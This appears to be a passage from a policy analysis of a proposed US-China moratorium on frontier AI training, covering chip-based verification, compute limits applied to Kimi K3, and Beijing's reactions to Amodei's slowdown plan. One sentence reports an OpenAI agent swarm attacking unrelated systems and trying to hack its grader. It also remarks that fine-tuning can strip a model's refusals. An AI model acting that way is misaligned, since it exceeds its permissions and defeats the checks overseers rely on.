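If a moratorium covered China too, there would be no race to catch up. The main question would be whether states could check that nobody was training above the limit, and Scher and colleagues base their answer on chips.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that TSMC needs. Under the draft, states would find existing chips, track new ones and move all but small groups of them into declared data centres. Inspectors there could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also limit the connections between chips, because training needs much faster ones than running a finished model does.

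Smaller numbers of chips are easier to hide. According to the paper, intelligence agencies could probably find a site with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

The draft's training limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
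- Above 10²², the developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Above 10²³, further training of an existing model is banned.
- Above 10²⁴, all training is banned.

These limits are low enough that nobody could train the equivalent of DeepSeek's R1 again in the same way, since R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so for published weights the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

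### What the limits would allow for Kimi K3

A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens, where active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, according to Yicai Global and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). A billion tokens of further training would therefore take 6 × 104 billion × 1 billion, or about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

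| Further training of Kimi K3 | Compute | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Free |
| 16 billion tokens | about 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins |
| 160 billion tokens | about 10²³ FLOP | Ban begins |
| 1 trillion tokens | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Banned, at six times the limit |

A billion tokens is plenty for adapting a model to a task or stripping out its refusals, so the compute limits would not prevent either, though they would rule out training on the scale of a trillion tokens. The uncertain cases are in between, such as K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training. If that post-training took fewer than 160 billion tokens, a developer could make a similar improvement during a moratorium with the inspectors' permission. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster if the limit also counted the compute used to generate the model's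 practice answers.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared data centre. K3's weights exceed the memory limit. Each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes half a byte in the 4-bit format that SemiAnalysis lists for K3, so the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, while 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold only 1.28 terabytes. Anyone running K3 at full speed would therefore normally do so where inspectors could see the chips. Someone could get below the limit by compressing the weights further or using slower memory, but retraining the whole model takes considerably more memory than running it.

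Small models are much harder to control. The name of Qwen4-35B-A3B indicates about 3 billion active parameters, so 10²² FLOP would be enough to train it on more than 500 billion further tokens without an inspector. People could also use that much compute to distil K3 into models that run on ordinary computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A moratorium might slow this, but the skills of today's large open-weight models would probably still spread to cheaper machines.

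People could also get more out of models without training them. An attacker who succeeds once in ten attempts can try more often, and AISI estimated that a full run at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Better tools would help too, and some are already public. The research notes *Kimi K3*, on Hugging Face, list six engineering packages that Moonshot published, including the platform it used for K3's reinforcement learning.

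So capability would keep rising under a moratorium, though probably more slowly and from a known base. The draft forbids publishing prohibited research, but none of its articles on training, chips or research forbids publishing weights. Negotiators would need to close this gap, because a company could train a model before the agreement, keep it closed and release it afterwards. That would raise the level of capability available to everyone without breaking any training limit. Beijing could very probably prevent such releases in China, and other governments would need similar powers.

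### Cheaper algorithms

A more serious objection is that better methods keep reducing the compute a given capability requires, so dangerous training will eventually fit below any limit. Scher and colleagues agree that the requirement is falling, and cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in about a year is close to that. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

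The paper's reply is to restrict the research itself. Its draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in some organisations and protecting whistleblowers. The paper describes this as feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

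This is the weakest part of the plan. A few people with ordinary computers are much harder to find than a data centre, and the paper concedes that a small project on a new kind of AI might need nothing more. Its count of researchers also dates from 2025, when it described existing models as not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much. K3 now writes chip code as well as the best US model does and, according to the Hugging Face notes, wrote two of the six published packages itself.

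The objection shows that limits on chips alone would become ineffective within a few years, and that a longer moratorium would also require controls on research. It does not show that a moratorium would fail at once. The objection also suggests that published methods threaten a moratorium more than published weights do, because K3's weights only give people access to K3, whereas a more efficient training method helps everyone who trains a model afterwards.

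### The case for compulsory publication

*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) argues the opposite, that open weights could slow frontier AI development. Gold, a software engineer, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the day Amodei called for a slowdown. The letter proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, but exempting internal models. Gold thinks ordinary regulation would protect the largest companies, because only they understand the technology well enough to help write the rules and can afford to comply with them.

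Gold says the law would require "real sacrifice" from Anthropic but does not explain how it would slow anyone down. Presumably, rival hosts would offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it, and investors would stop paying for ever larger training runs. That could well reduce spending at companies whose business is selling access to closed models.

Chinese experience suggests a weaker effect. Moonshot kept building larger models even though it published their weights, and its API revenue reportedly still grew. Licences that require large hosts to pay would preserve some of the developer's profit, unless the law banned such licences.

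The exemption for internal models is an obvious way around the law, although Gold says there is nothing in it "to game or dodge". A company could keep its best model private and sell the software or research the model produced. Any frontier model a company did release would become part of the floor on the same day. AISI values the current lag because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to prepare, and they would lose that time under Gold's law.

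## Would China join a moratorium?

In September 2026, China rejected an American proposal for a slowdown whose terms would have kept it behind. That rejection is weak evidence about whether China would join a moratorium, under which both countries would stop.

### What the Americans proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, progress had become much faster since the summer because AI had started helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

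The plan, published on 12 September, had three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones where possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Training would continue throughout. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research.

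The terms for China were much less attractive. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, act against chip smugglers, and stop Chinese users from reaching foreign data centres remotely. Amodei also wrote that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Chip controls would help keep China from overtaking American labs if those labs slowed down and China did not. But a Chinese official would see the plan as a request for China to slow down, accept fewer chips, and remain behind the United States.

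Amodei (2026) kept those terms in the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He supports coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So one of the best-known American advocates of a slowdown opposes a moratorium too.

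### Beijing's replies

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and called for AI development to be open and inclusive. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, took this as a rejection of a slowdown. But according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Guo had been asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Guo's quoted words don't mention the pace of development.

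China's commerce ministry was harsher. Stan reports that it called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". This too is an objection to American motives, and it doesn't show what Beijing would do if offered equal limits.

Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University said stricter tests, audits and compliance rules could create such barriers, because established companies can absorb the cost while later entrants and smaller companies would struggle to.

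Global Times supported the charge of bad faith by pointing to Anthropic's finances. The essay appeared the day after reports that the company planned to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years. This evidence is weaker than the newspaper suggests, because Amodei never proposed to stop training, and a company that only slows down still needs a lot of computing power. Liu's point about costs holds even if Amodei is sincere. It probably applies more strongly to open-weight developers, since a regulator would want more testing before a release that nobody can take back.

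The best Chinese objection came from Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator whom Stan quotes. Xiang noted that Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet advocates restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Different terms could answer that objection. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia similarly told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms. But Su also described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, which would be a reason to resist limits from any source.

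Open weights come up in these arguments mostly as something a slowdown would damage. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that such models challenge a few American companies' monopoly on technology and pricing. Both were explaining their distrust of the proposal, and neither said that China's open releases would make a halt impossible.

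### Chinese worries about losing control

Xi has also expressed concern about AI. During the September visit to Washington, he said that "AI must be kept under human control" and called for joint efforts to prevent its misuse. Channing Lee, writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, asks whose control Xi meant. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which blurs the distinction between keeping models under their developers' control and keeping the population under the Party's supervision.

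Lee's main evidence is an essay that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in September. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He wrote that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to deepen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing development.

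Lee concludes that the Chinese debate is mostly about control versus speed, whereas the American one is about safety versus speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator favor control. The planning and industry ministries favor speed, and the "AI+" plan expects them to raise the use of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some people in China do worry about frontier risks, including at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has drawn up "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, but they have much less influence than either group. Lee also finds little sign in published military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint.

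Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Lee thinks that Chinese companies worry more about breaking rules on political content, because a violation could put them out of business much sooner than a catastrophe would. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argued on 1 December that the industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

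Lee's account suggests that nobody powerful in Beijing is pressing for a moratorium, but also that one would harm Beijing's interests less than it might seem. Factories, hospitals and ministries could still adopt existing models during a halt to large training runs, and the industrial ministries give adoption exceptional priority. The security ministry might even welcome a halt, since it would have fewer new models to learn to control. These are inferences about what would suit the ministries, and no Chinese official has made this argument in public statements about Amodei's plan.

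In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu says he expects AI to match his own specialised programming within six months or a year. He keeps working on it because other companies' models would end his career anyway if he slowed down. A binding agreement helps in this situation, since everyone might prefer to stop but nobody gains by stopping alone. Yet Liu also wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it.

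### The summit and the Shenzhen talks

Few observers expected Trump and Xi to agree on a slowdown in September. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement, while in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was also doubtful, but warned against ruling out a deal.

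Trump was not keen on a slowdown either, so Beijing would have had no willing partner in Washington even if it had wanted a moratorium. Forlini reports that ten days before the meeting, Trump wrote that the only guardrails the United States needed were a strong and smart president. Just before the talks he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too.

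The two governments did agree to two narrower measures, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about incidents involving very advanced AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Lee said neither side "agreed to slow anything down", and neither measure limits training, lets inspectors into a data centre or restricts the publication of weights.

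The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that by October the governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of their leaders' next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he hoped to use the meeting to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing large models (凤凰网 [Phoenix], *Bessent: US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" With China at Shenzhen APEC*, 2026). The governments had already agreed on an incident channel in September, but since Bessent still hoped to build one, it was probably not yet working.

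China's chair of the APEC officials' meeting, Chen Xu, said in Shenzhen on 17 November that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) describes the consensus as being about safe deployment and responsible use. A country could follow it, along with everything on Bessent's list, while training larger models every year.

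Shared testing standards could still be useful for a later agreement, because inspectors would need a common way to judge what a model can do. Unofficial contacts may also help. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* that in October a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters to discuss international cooperation on AI risks. Such a visit can build some trust between specialists, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

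### Whether openness is the obstacle

Western opponents of a slowdown or pause have different reasons. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. The benefit to China is a serious objection to a halt by American companies alone, since Chinese labs might catch up within months, but a much weaker objection to an agreement that halts development in both countries.

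Amodei's objection is about who would have the most powerful AI, so a Chinese lead would worry him even if every Chinese model were closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes him in July 2026 as saying that a ban on open-weight models "would not address my most serious national security concerns". He asked instead for measures including tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment reaching authoritarian governments. He did not think open weights were harmless, and he rejected the claim that they necessarily make AI safer.

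Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, are more hopeful about a deal. They argue that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual agreement. But Chinese commentators already see American restrictions as proof of bad faith. A threat might work if Washington clearly offered to withdraw it in return for a deal, but controls that stay in place whatever China does give Beijing no reason to agree.

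Supporters of a slowdown also focus on getting both countries to comply. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the pseudonymous josefely (2026) uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one country fails, then goes through ways each side could check on the other. josefely imagines an agreement following a "warning shot", an incident that frightens both governments. Such an incident seems more likely to lead to a moratorium than an essay by an American chief executive.

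None of these arguments depends on Chinese weights being open. Open models are central to the 2025 Interconnects essay, but it is about access to AI, not a halt to training.

Rivalry, chip controls and distrust are larger obstacles to a moratorium than open release, which is partly a response to them. If China closed all its models, Trump would still object to constraints, Amodei would still fear a Chinese lead, and Beijing would still resent the chip controls. If Washington offered equal limits and relief from those controls, China's complaint about American hegemony would be much weaker, even if Chinese labs kept publishing their models.

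China's open-weight strategy gives it more to lose by joining a moratorium. China has promised poorer countries access to AI, and its influence over those that adopt its models comes largely from their expectation of better ones. A moratorium would end the supply of more powerful models, and companies such as Moonshot would lose some of their appeal. But Beijing has already drafted rules that would let it withhold some technology, so it does not treat openness as non-negotiable.

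A moratorium would also treat China better than Amodei's slowdown in one way. If the founder of DeepSeek is right that China has about 5% of American computing power, a single limit on training compute would take far more away from the United States. But a halt would also freeze China's lag of a few months. Negotiators might make this easier for China to accept by sharing the benefits of the leading models, though Washington would have to trust China with them.

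Beijing would probably find inspection harder to accept than an end to open releases. Under MIRI's draft treaty, American inspectors would have to approve some training runs on Chinese soil, and governments would interview researchers about their work. China treats AI as a matter of sovereignty and political security, so it would find this very intrusive, and the United States might too. The incident channel requires far less, since each government only has to tell the other when something has gone wrong. If either government refuses to do even that, neither seems likely to let inspectors into its data centres.
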